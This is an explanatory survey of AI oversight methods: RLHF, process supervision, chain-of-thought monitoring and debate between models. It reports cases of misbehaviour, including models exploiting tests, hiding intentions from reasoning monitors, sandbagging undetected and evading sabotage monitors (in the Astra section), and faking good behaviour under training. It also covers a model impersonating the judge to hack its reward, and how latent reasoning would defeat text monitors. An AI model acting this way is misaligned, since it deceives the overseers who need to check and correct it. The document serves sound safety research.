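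Post-training now combines RLHF with reinforcement learning on other kinds of reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked results, then a stage for software engineering, and finally RLHF to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. For work too open-ended for automatic checks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards based on rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria. A model judges an answer against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage of post-training. Its experiments use no drift penalty, which suggests that the penalty is less important when the reward doesn't come from a model of human preferences.

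Training stages differ in how much of the 2017 idea they keep. Stages that use automatic checks keep very little of it, because the reward is again something a program can calculate, like the game scores that Christiano and colleagues deliberately withheld. Rubrics use human judgment to write the criteria, which makes them closer to a constitution than to a set of comparisons. The original idea is clearest in training for qualities that no program can check. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a separate "alignment teacher" model trained mainly with RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. The reward model compares each answer with a fixed answer from another developer's model and scores it on several criteria, so this stage mixes comparisons with rubrics.

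The developers of the most capable models may balance these rewards differently, but they disclose less about their training than NVIDIA does.

### Whether RLHF was ever shelved

Under a strict definition, RLHF was shelved research from 2017 until InstructGPT, because no released model was known to depend on it. But an idea can stay out of products in two very different ways. In one, nobody adapts it as the systems around it change, and anyone who later wants it must start from the old papers. In the other, a team keeps developing it and always has a fairly recent version working.

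Researchers developed RLHF continuously. The longest gap between the four papers from 2017 to 2022 was a little over two years. Paul Christiano was an author of all four, and each later paper shared several authors with the one before it. OpenAI researchers worked on every step, and from 2019 they were adapting the method to the company's own language models. Ouyang and colleagues write that they deliberately chose to improve current systems because the feedback would show what worked and force them to "keep pace with progress in machine learning".

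The method therefore never depended on written records alone. When labellers' habits led to copied summaries in 2019, some of the same researchers could change the labelling for the next project. A team that picked up the 2019 paper ten years later would have had the formulas and some of the code, but might have had to relearn how to manage labellers.

RLHF also had a commercial advantage that many safety methods lack. It made models more useful to customers, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* adds that it reduces behaviour that companies want to avoid for ordinary business reasons, such as insults. Developers therefore had good reason to pay to rebuild it for each generation of models. There may be no one to do that work for a method whose only benefit is protection against a future danger.

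Defenders of the idea-transfer argument can reply that continuous development explains who rebuilt the method and why the rebuilding was quick, but not why it worked. If learning from comparisons had relied on some peculiarity of game-playing networks, the same team could have spent years on language models and failed. People outside the original group also used the idea. Researchers at Stanford developed DPO, and others adapted it to diffusion models about two years later.

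In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Those earlier methods learned from human preferences in much simpler settings and used features that researchers had chosen by hand. The field was still active, with new papers in most years between 2011 and 2017. The Bradley-Terry formula is much older, but researchers had used related methods in the meantime to rank search results.

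The reply is right about architecture, since RLHF requires only a model that can produce alternative answers and a training method that can make some of them more likely. But the history can't show how long it would take to revive a neglected method, because no one had to revive one.

RLHF also needs a supervisor who can tell which answer is better, and that requirement may go unmet long before the architecture becomes a problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that people cannot give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own abilities. AI feedback may help, but according to the paper, there was no known demonstration as of 2025 that it works when the judging model is much weaker than the model in training. Debate between models is one proposal for improving that feedback. RLHF's success on tasks people could judge is therefore limited evidence about methods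 for tasks they can't.

### Whether a method added after pretraining is built in

RLHF is built in, in the sense that it changes the model's weights, but nobody has to plan for it before pretraining. OpenAI had already released GPT-3 when it used RLHF to turn the model into InstructGPT. The final training of the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day), under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The 60 petaflop/s-days don't include labelling or earlier training steps.

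The claim that oversight methods must go into training is true of RLHF, but a developer can still adopt RLHF late. It requires access to the model's weights, which limits who can use it, but it does not need a place in the original design. An airbag does, because it needs space in the steering wheel, so it is limited in when it can be added as well as in who can add it.

Other oversight methods may be harder to add than RLHF. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong supervision as easy to combine with current pipelines, in which a model gains most of its abilities during pretraining. It describes debate and iterated amplification as assuming that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. The paper still presents it as plausible that developers could fit debate into current systems at a competitive cost,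 but nobody can infer that from RLHF's record.

Adding a method late can also make it less effective. If a model became deceptive during pretraining, it might behave well under RLHF just to avoid further changes, and then behave differently after release. A developer could add RLHF to such a model as easily as OpenAI added it to GPT-3, but labellers comparing its answers might see nothing wrong.

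## Supervising a model's reasoning steps

RLHF scores finished answers, whereas process supervision scores each step of a solution so that the model learns to reason soundly as well as reach the right result. Process supervision worked well in mathematics experiments in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek built a strong reasoning model by rewarding right answers without scoring the steps. This kind of training also led models to write out long reasoning in ordinary language, which overseers could then read. By September 2026, however, OpenAI was reporting that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

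### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

A bag holds 10 cups of flour, and each cake takes 1.5 cups. How much flour is left after 3 cakes? Suppose a model writes this solution:

| Step | Outcome-based reward | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 3 cakes, and each takes 1.5 cups. | – | Correct |
| 2. 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the cakes take 4.5 cups. | – | Incorrect |
| 3. 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so 5.5 cups are left. | 1 (right answer) | Incorrect |

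Step 2 adds where it should multiply. By coincidence, both operations give 4.5, so the final answer is right and the solution earns the full outcome-based reward. Training then makes the whole solution more likely, including the bad step. For 4 cakes, the same method would give 5.5 cups of flour instead of 6.

The step labels show where the mistake happens. The subtraction in step 3 is fine, but a common labelling rule also counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. If the model had instead multiplied correctly and then made a mistake in the subtraction, step labels would show that the first two steps were sound, while an outcome-based reward would just be zero.

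Supervising steps takes more human labour than checking final answers, because a program can compare 5.5 with an answer key but a person has to read and judge each step. Researchers therefore train a step-level reward model (often called a process reward model) on a limited number of labelled steps and use it to score the rest.

### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers started from a language model with 70 billion parameters. To train one version using only final answers as feedback, they had it generate 96 solutions to each problem and fine-tuned it on the ones that ended in the right number. They trained another version to imitate human-written solutions step by step.

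In testing, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose one by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model. For the step-level reward model, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. People also checked for faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | How researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty step despite right answer |
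|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers more often reached a right answer by bad reasoning. The figures for faulty steps are rough, because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. Counting only the faults that both raters saw would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting every fault that either rater saw would raise it to 31.7%.

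Unexpectedly, the reward model trained on final answers agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. Reinforcement learning against this reward model cut faulty steps in the answer-only version from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any step labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this might not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other settings, for example, an assistant may well raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

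Part of the interest in process supervision comes from this safety concern. A system rewarded for a result can gain by interfering with how people measure that result, but if people judge each action on its merits, the action's later effects on the measurement earn no reward. Uesato and colleagues had not tested this argument. They advised rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and supervising the process otherwise.

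In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on MATH, a dataset of much harder problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and found that process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision. Their best model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. They also made labeling more efficient by choosing which solutions people should label.

These results were strongest for picking the best of many finished solutions. In the GSM8K experiment, reinforcement learning against the step-level reward model reduced wrong final answers only slightly, from 14.1% to 12.9%, and left the rate of faulty steps about the same. This suggested that step scores might not work well as the main reward in large-scale training.

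### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from a pretrained base model. On mathematics, code and logic problems, training rewarded the model for a correct final answer or for code that passed its tests. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in separately marked sections, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

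For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training algorithm compared each one's score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. All the steps in a solution share one advantage, so every step in the flour solution would get 1.7, including the bad one. Even so, training with this method raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

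DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models, and the paper gives three reasons for not relying on them. General reasoning has no obvious unit to count as a step. Intermediate steps are hard to check, because models label them poorly and people can't label enough of them. A model trained against a learned reward model inevitably learns to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the pipeline.

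Learned reward models in general can be exploited, and DeepSeek also avoided outcome-based ones for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek acknowledges that step-level reward models can rank finished solutions or guide a search. It describes its own attempts as unsuccessful but says others might still make the approach work. DeepSeek knew the method well, since Zhihong Shao, one of R1's core contributors, had published on process-based rewards the year before.

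DeepSeek's choice was also consistent with the advice from 2022, because mathematics and code have reliable measures of success. The change in the training pipeline removed the setting where researchers had tested process supervision most thoroughly, but it did little to settle how to train models on work that no program can check.

### Step-level reward models since 2025

Researchers have kept working on the problems that DeepSeek described. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper way to label solution steps for mathematics problems that include images. A program takes the solution up to a given step, has the model finish it many times and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. If most attempts succeed, the step counts as sound. This removes the need for an expert, but like outcome-based reward, it can miss a faulty step when the final answer is right. From the faulty step 2 in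 the flour problem, nearly every continuation would arrive at 5.5 cups, so the step would score highly.

Several papers extend step checking beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to models that look up documents before answering, where each step has to be both logical and supported by the retrieved passages. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols and lists earlier step checkers for science and medicine. *VersaPRM* (2025) covers several fields and counts a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify, even if it might be right. That rule makes sense for homework problems, but it would penalise good work that the supervisor can't easily check, which is the kind of work scalable oversight is meant to supervise.

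Models still tend to exploit the scorer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores may learn the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better, and proposes using a verifier to gate the step-level signal. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with checks that a program can run on each part of a solution. It also describes work by others that trains step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

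All of this work is experimental, and none of it is evidence that a developer trains a released model on step scores. Process supervision is therefore still shelved in the sense used here, but a team that wanted to use it in 2026 would find recent code and data, and pitfalls already identified.

### How answer-only training produced readable reasoning

As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to thousands. The model began to check its work, reconsider and try other approaches, because solutions that included these steps were more often right. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the finished R1 model averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

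Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why such text is useful to an overseer. Inside a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and it returns to the lower layers only when the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text. Models learn to write from human language during pretraining, so by default they use words in roughly the way people do. They often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it.

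Another advantage of rewarding only answers is that the model is under no direct pressure to make its reasoning look good. Models that exploited a flaw in a test have often stated the plan in their reasoning, with phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads the plan can stop the action that follows. Several developers now rely on such monitors, especially since the incidents of 2026.

A model's written reasoning is still an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, a philosophy paper (Šekrst, 2026), collects the evidence. In one experiment, researchers slipped hints into questions, and the rate at which models mentioned a hint they had used was often below a fifth. In other experiments, only some of the reasoning steps affected the answer. The text had more influence on problems that needed more computation and in models trained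 for reasoning, which fits Korbak and colleagues' explanation. A monitor that reads the reasoning is therefore most useful for catching misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning, and a transcript with no sign of misbehaviour is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Process supervision can conflict with chain-of-thought monitoring, which didn't grow out of it. Process supervision puts training pressure on the model's reasoning, and the monitor is more trustworthy without that pressure. A developer that revived process supervision to improve a model's reasoning might lose some of its ability to see when the model intends to misbehave.

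### What could make the text unreadable

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from several AI companies and research organisations, called monitorability fragile and named four threats to it.

Outcome-based reward doesn't depend on whether a model's reasoning is legible, so the text could drift away from ordinary language as developers spend more computing power on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero already mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 by fine-tuning on readable examples and adding a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. That reward made the model perform slightly worse.

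Developers can also put direct pressure on the reasoning text, for instance by rewarding it for being short, polite or free of visible bad intentions. Experiments have found that too much of this pressure teaches models to hide their intentions while they continue to misbehave. DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final answer alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it ran this risk when it scored safety, because it judged the reasoning too. It also used a language reward, which can make reasoning easier to read without making it more honest.

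Indirect pressure on a model's reasoning is harder to avoid. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers can also change its written reasoning. Over several rounds, even using a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks may favour models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses.

The remaining threat is latent reasoning, in which a model works through several steps in its internal activations without writing them down. This can remove the need for written reasoning altogether, whereas the other pressures degrade the text gradually, and developers may be able to measure and partly reverse that damage.

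### How latent reasoning removes the text channel

In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through the layers once. The model then writes a new token and starts again from the first layer with that token added to the input. A 40-layer model must therefore write an intermediate result into the text halfway through any calculation that needs 80 layers' worth of dependent steps.

One way around this is a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, which sends the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before writing each token. If it runs 20 of its 40 layers three times, each token gets 80 layers of processing. The calculation now fits between one written token and the next, and the intermediate result exists only as a list of numbers. Other designs go further and pass internal numbers from step to step where a reasoning model would write words,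 so that in the extreme case the model would write only its final answer.

Overseers could not adapt a text monitor to work on such a model, so they would have to look at its actions or try to read its internals, for example with probes.

Developers have commercial reasons to move in this direction. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50 to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it. Kahn reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed legible.

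### What the measurements show

OpenAI had earlier built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. According to Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm that summarised the work, leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped.

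OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of coded messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

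Astra's system card, a technical document, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card also reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. As quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card bases its finding on OpenAI's standard evaluations and gives results both with and without pressure on the model to evade monitoring. The trade publication Forkast cites the card's figures for controllability, a measure of how far a model can control its own reasoning text, which rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Forkast describes this rise as an improvement, but it is a disadvantage for monitoring.

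A model can be harder to monitor and still behave better. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But if a company trusts such a finding partly because it can read the model's reasoning, it has less evidence for the finding when the reasoning reveals less.

The measurements also don't identify the cause. According to Sify, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed a link between looping and Astra's lower monitorability, and that the connection is much weaker than some headlines suggest. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. A fair test would require training two models that differ only in whether they have recurrent depth, and no such comparison at Astra's scale is public. Although Astra is good evidence that monitorability can fall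 from one model to the next, it provides little evidence that a change of architecture caused the fall.

### Whether developers can keep reasoning readable

One reply is that developers can choose to protect the text, since the threats depend largely on their decisions. DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance for more readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues advise developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing an architecture or releasing a model. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version. OpenAI has measured monitorability and published the results, and it describes preserving monitorability as "a core goal" of its research.

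OpenAI's experience also shows that good intentions are little guarantee that a developer will preserve monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper. A little over a year later, OpenAI released a model with substantially lower monitorability. It may have had good reasons, since Korbak and colleagues themselves allow a developer to trade some monitorability for better alignment. But they don't say how much monitorability is enough, so developers have no agreed limit on how much they can trade away.

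Competition makes the choice harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the 2025 paper, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo called for an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. Airbag designers needed no such agreement about the physics of a crash, because no carmaker could save money by changing it. A chain-of-thought monitor, however, depends on reasoning that stays readable only as long as developers are willing to pay to keep it that way.

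A second reply is that particular techniques may fail, but the habit of checking steps will probably survive them. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives this some support. It cites findings that most existing step-level reward models fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and that general language models do better when simply prompted to criticise each step. Checking steps was still worth doing after the specially trained checkers had fallen behind, and newer models could do it with little preparation.

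Supervisors could also keep checking steps without written reasoning by checking actions instead. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that their distinction applies to any sequence of actions, and that reasoning steps were the only actions in their dataset. An agent that doesn't write out its reasoning still has to run commands, edit files and send messages, and a supervisor can judge each of these. Actions are harder to judge, though. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* observes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so researchers estimate this from how the task turns out. An overseer who must wait for the outcome loses much of the early warning that readable reasoning provides.

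## Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for competing answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Eight years later, no developer has publicly confirmed training a released model through debate, which makes it the clearest case of oversight research still waiting to be deployed. Meanwhile, later proofs have improved the theory by dropping some of the first paper's least realistic assumptions. Experiments have given mixed results, but in 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind found that debate training made a model less likely to learn to fool its judge.

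### How a debate works

Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater who gave more true and useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning, so the game is zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which favours Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and gives up. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

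When the debaters compare two places, the judge hears only the line of argument they thought mattered most, not a full comparison. The method therefore depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a model trained to win will learn to answer honestly, and people can use its answers without holding a debate each time.

### What the 2018 theorem shows

A judge who can check one small step can settle a dispute about an enormous calculation if the debaters play perfectly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 prime numbers up to 16, when there are 6. The rules make her say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims 4 up to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second count. Alice splits that range and claims 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the 2, and after two more splits Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime.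 The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Doubling the range adds one round, so about 20 rounds would cover the numbers up to a million.

The theorem expresses this in terms of computational complexity. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, q the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' statements. Alice can win if:

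∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. With no statements, the judge can settle only the problems it could solve alone, a class called P. One statement from Alice extends this to NP, the problems whose solutions the judge can check. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer.

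Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe the theorem in "AI safety via debate" as an analogy, since they don't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, but for numbers hundreds of digits long, he could not count the primes in any realistic amount of time.

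### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Limits on computing power can help a dishonest debater. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor x, which would take him far too long. He therefore loses the debate even though he is right. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with people.

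*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of an argument, the other points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For example, a model could draft a long contract, and human raters would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

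The proof also covers raters who disagree. Alice then states how likely a rater is to accept a step, and the judge compares her figure with real ratings. The number of ratings needed does not grow with the length of the argument, as long as small shifts in individual judgments have little effect on the conclusion. But with the paper's constants, checking one disputed step would take roughly 20 million ratings, even if the conclusion shifted no more than the individual judgments did. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer. A more lasting restriction is that Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time.

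In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice again splits her argument into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each one is true, instead of finding the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose she offers four subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 75%. If Alice picks one at random and says that his estimate is too low, a human check gives her this reward:

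reward = truth − 0.75

Here truth is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Alice gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so on average she gains nothing by hiding the flaw. The general theorem shows that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with computing effort comparable to hers. But each extra subclaim in a round multiplies the bound on his effort by about eight, so each round has to have few subclaims.

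An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one that survives small errors in its subclaims. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance of a wrong conclusion. But if an argument needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each could, in the worst case, make the whole argument fail. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it safe but less useful.

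The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks with each level of subclaims. With five levels and the drug example's degree of stability, the guaranteed average reward is only 1/4,096, while the reward from the last round alone can be as high as 1. Such a small signal might be hard to detect in training.

The first version of this proof had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, later found and corrected it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. A team that had taken the 2025 version off the shelf would have relied on a faulty theorem.

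### What depends on the model

None of these theorems requires a transformer, or even a neural network. In them, a debater is anything that takes in a question and the debate so far and produces a statement. Irving and colleagues stress that debate does not restrict the models' structure, and they wanted this freedom so that safe methods could compete with unsafe ones. The theorems are therefore the best candidates among oversight results to survive a change of architecture. They could apply even to a model with latent reasoning, because the judge relies on the debaters' statements and does not need to read their chains of thought.

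But a theorem is useful to a developer only if its conditions hold for a real model and judge.

| Protocol | Computing power of an honest debater | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited | The judge can settle the final point |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Polynomial | The debater can write out an argument that people could check in full |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | For Bob, comparable to his opponent's | Alice can answer her own subclaims, and her argument is stable |

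The protocols also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this might overestimate AI systems' abilities. Training also has to find the honest strategy, and a proof that one exists does not show that a particular algorithm will reach it. Some protocols let the judge cross-examine separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. With a language model, developers can keep the copies separate by deleting earlier messages from the context, but a system with a memory they couldn't clear might keep its answers consistent across copies.

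Developers would have to test these conditions again for each new model, much as carmakers calibrate crash sensors for each new car, but they could reuse the theorem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) already uses the formal framework to study protocols with one model instead of two. It addresses the same kind of problem, in which the answer depends on queries to an outside source such as human judgment.

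### Experiments before 2026

The 2018 paper included a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won for 88.9% of the images. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what they showed, so the test left out much of what makes a debate in ordinary language difficult.

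Parrish and colleagues ran the first trials in language in 2022, having people hold one-turn and two-turn debates about hard reading-comprehension questions. In its review of earlier work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither format significantly improved the human judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a source text that the judge could not see. With skilled human debaters, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The study found no such improvement with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) did find gains with language models when the text was hidden from the judge, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

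These gains may be weak evidence that debate helps with scalable oversight. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by giving the judge evidence from it. A supervisor of advanced AI may have all the evidence and still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a paper led by Kenton, comes closer to that situation. It tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and tasks with images. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone.

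Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the ability gap between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They compared debate with the party game Mafia, a wargame and a contest over backdoors in code. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given rating gap, but that success rates in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

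Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which each supervised model helps to supervise a stronger one. Each added step raises the chance that the chain fails. If each of four steps had an independent 90% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time. A debate protocol could therefore become inadequate because models became more capable, even if their architecture and training pipeline stayed the same.

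### Debate as a source of reward

A judge that supplies a training signal has to recognise wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps it do so. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

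The judges were scored by macro-F1, which combines how well a judge identifies correct answers with how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
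| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Coding | +1.4, possibly due to chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Coding | −0.2, possibly due to chance |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of those from consultancy but only 16–31% of those from debate. In debate, it tended to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result gives developers something to test before they rely on a debate. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a developer could add one critique to a finished model's answers without any debate training.

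Better labels don't guarantee a better model, because the model may still learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained played both the solver, Alice, and a critic, Bob, who argued against each solution. Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice did not receive.

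The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Debate largely prevented this. With debate, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is the more useful result because a developer wouldn't know when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

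The result required careful tuning. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques and train more slowly, for more steps. Without the length limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that current models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with another model and easier problems. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the easier problems led that team to weaken its model artificially.

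In early trials, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not train alongside the solver, and these did no better than having no critic. This is direct evidence that, for at least this form of debate, a developer has to train the critic with the solver and could not prepare a good one in advance to attach later. The design is easier to reuse than a trained critic, because the critic and the solver can both start from whatever model the developer has at the time.

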